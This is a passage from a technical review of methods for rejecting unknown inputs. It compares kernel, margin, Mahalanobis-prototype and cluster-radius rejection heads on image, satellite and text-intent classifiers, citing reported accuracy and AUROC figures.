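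They compared the kernel head with the usual head in five self-supervised methods on four image datasets. Averaged over the methods, the best accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 92% with kernels and 90% without. On a dataset with 50 classes, it was 54% with kernels and 55% without. They recommend three layers of Gaussian kernels. These stacks trained without a depression mechanism on top of a ResNet-50 that was still being trained, which supports the view that the depression mechanism causes much of the difficulty in Khanna and colleagues' network. However, the ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it did not have to learn its features from scratch.

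The study uses the kernels to judge the extractor, with a score that is highest when the distances between centres match the kernel widths. Across training runs, the correlation between this score and classification accuracy was 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the dataset. The study does not test rejection. The centres have no class labels, and good spacing between them does not show that unfamiliar images land far from all of them.

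### Other distance heads on pretrained models

Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, compares frozen features under the same rejection rule. The task is to identify 306 small bronze statues in Wrocław, many of them nearly alike. The system compares a new photograph with stored ones and names the statue with the best match. Kargın simulated an unknown statue by removing all of a statue's photographs from the store. The table gives the share of unknown statues accepted when the threshold accepts 90% of known ones. The margin is the difference in similarity between the best-matching and second-best-matching statues.

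| Frozen features | Threshold on best similarity | Threshold on margin |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.4% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| DINOv2 | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| DINOv3 | 21.6% | 7.7% |

Both the features and the rule matter, and here the relative score beats the absolute one for every extractor. An unknown dwarf looks much like several known dwarves, so it gets a high similarity but a small margin. A margin can fail when an input is far from all the stored photographs, but none of the unknown inputs here was. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) combines the two approaches on frozen features. An input must lie close enough to a class's training examples and fit that class better than its competitors, and failing either test badly raises the risk of rejection.

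*RSAJEV* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal language model as the feature extractor for classifying satellite images. The model receives an image and a lettered list of classes, and its usual head picks a letter. RSAJEV instead uses a Mahalanobis distance to compare the model's last hidden state with class prototypes, each averaged over a few reference images. The prototypes detected unseen classes better than the letter head in all four settings, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.38 to 0.96. An AUROC of 0.38 means that the letter head tended to assign higher confidence to unseen classes than to seen ones. Since both heads use the same hidden state, the improvement must come from the prototype head and its reference images.

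Text classifiers face the same problem when a user's request is not one of the known kinds. To detect such requests, *SIKA-GP* (2026) puts a Gaussian process head on a pretrained language model. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, instead run k-means on frozen sentence features to find two centroids for each kind of request. Each centroid has its own radius, r = μ + λs, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from its training sentences. The system rejects a sentence that lies outside every radius.

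In every setting, this rule gave the best balance of precision and recall on out-of-scope requests among the eight methods compared. It can still reject familiar requests. On a dataset with 150 kinds of request, Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5. If the distances followed a normal distribution, 31% of a cluster's own training sentences would lie outside its radius, and the system would reject those that did not fall within another cluster's radius.
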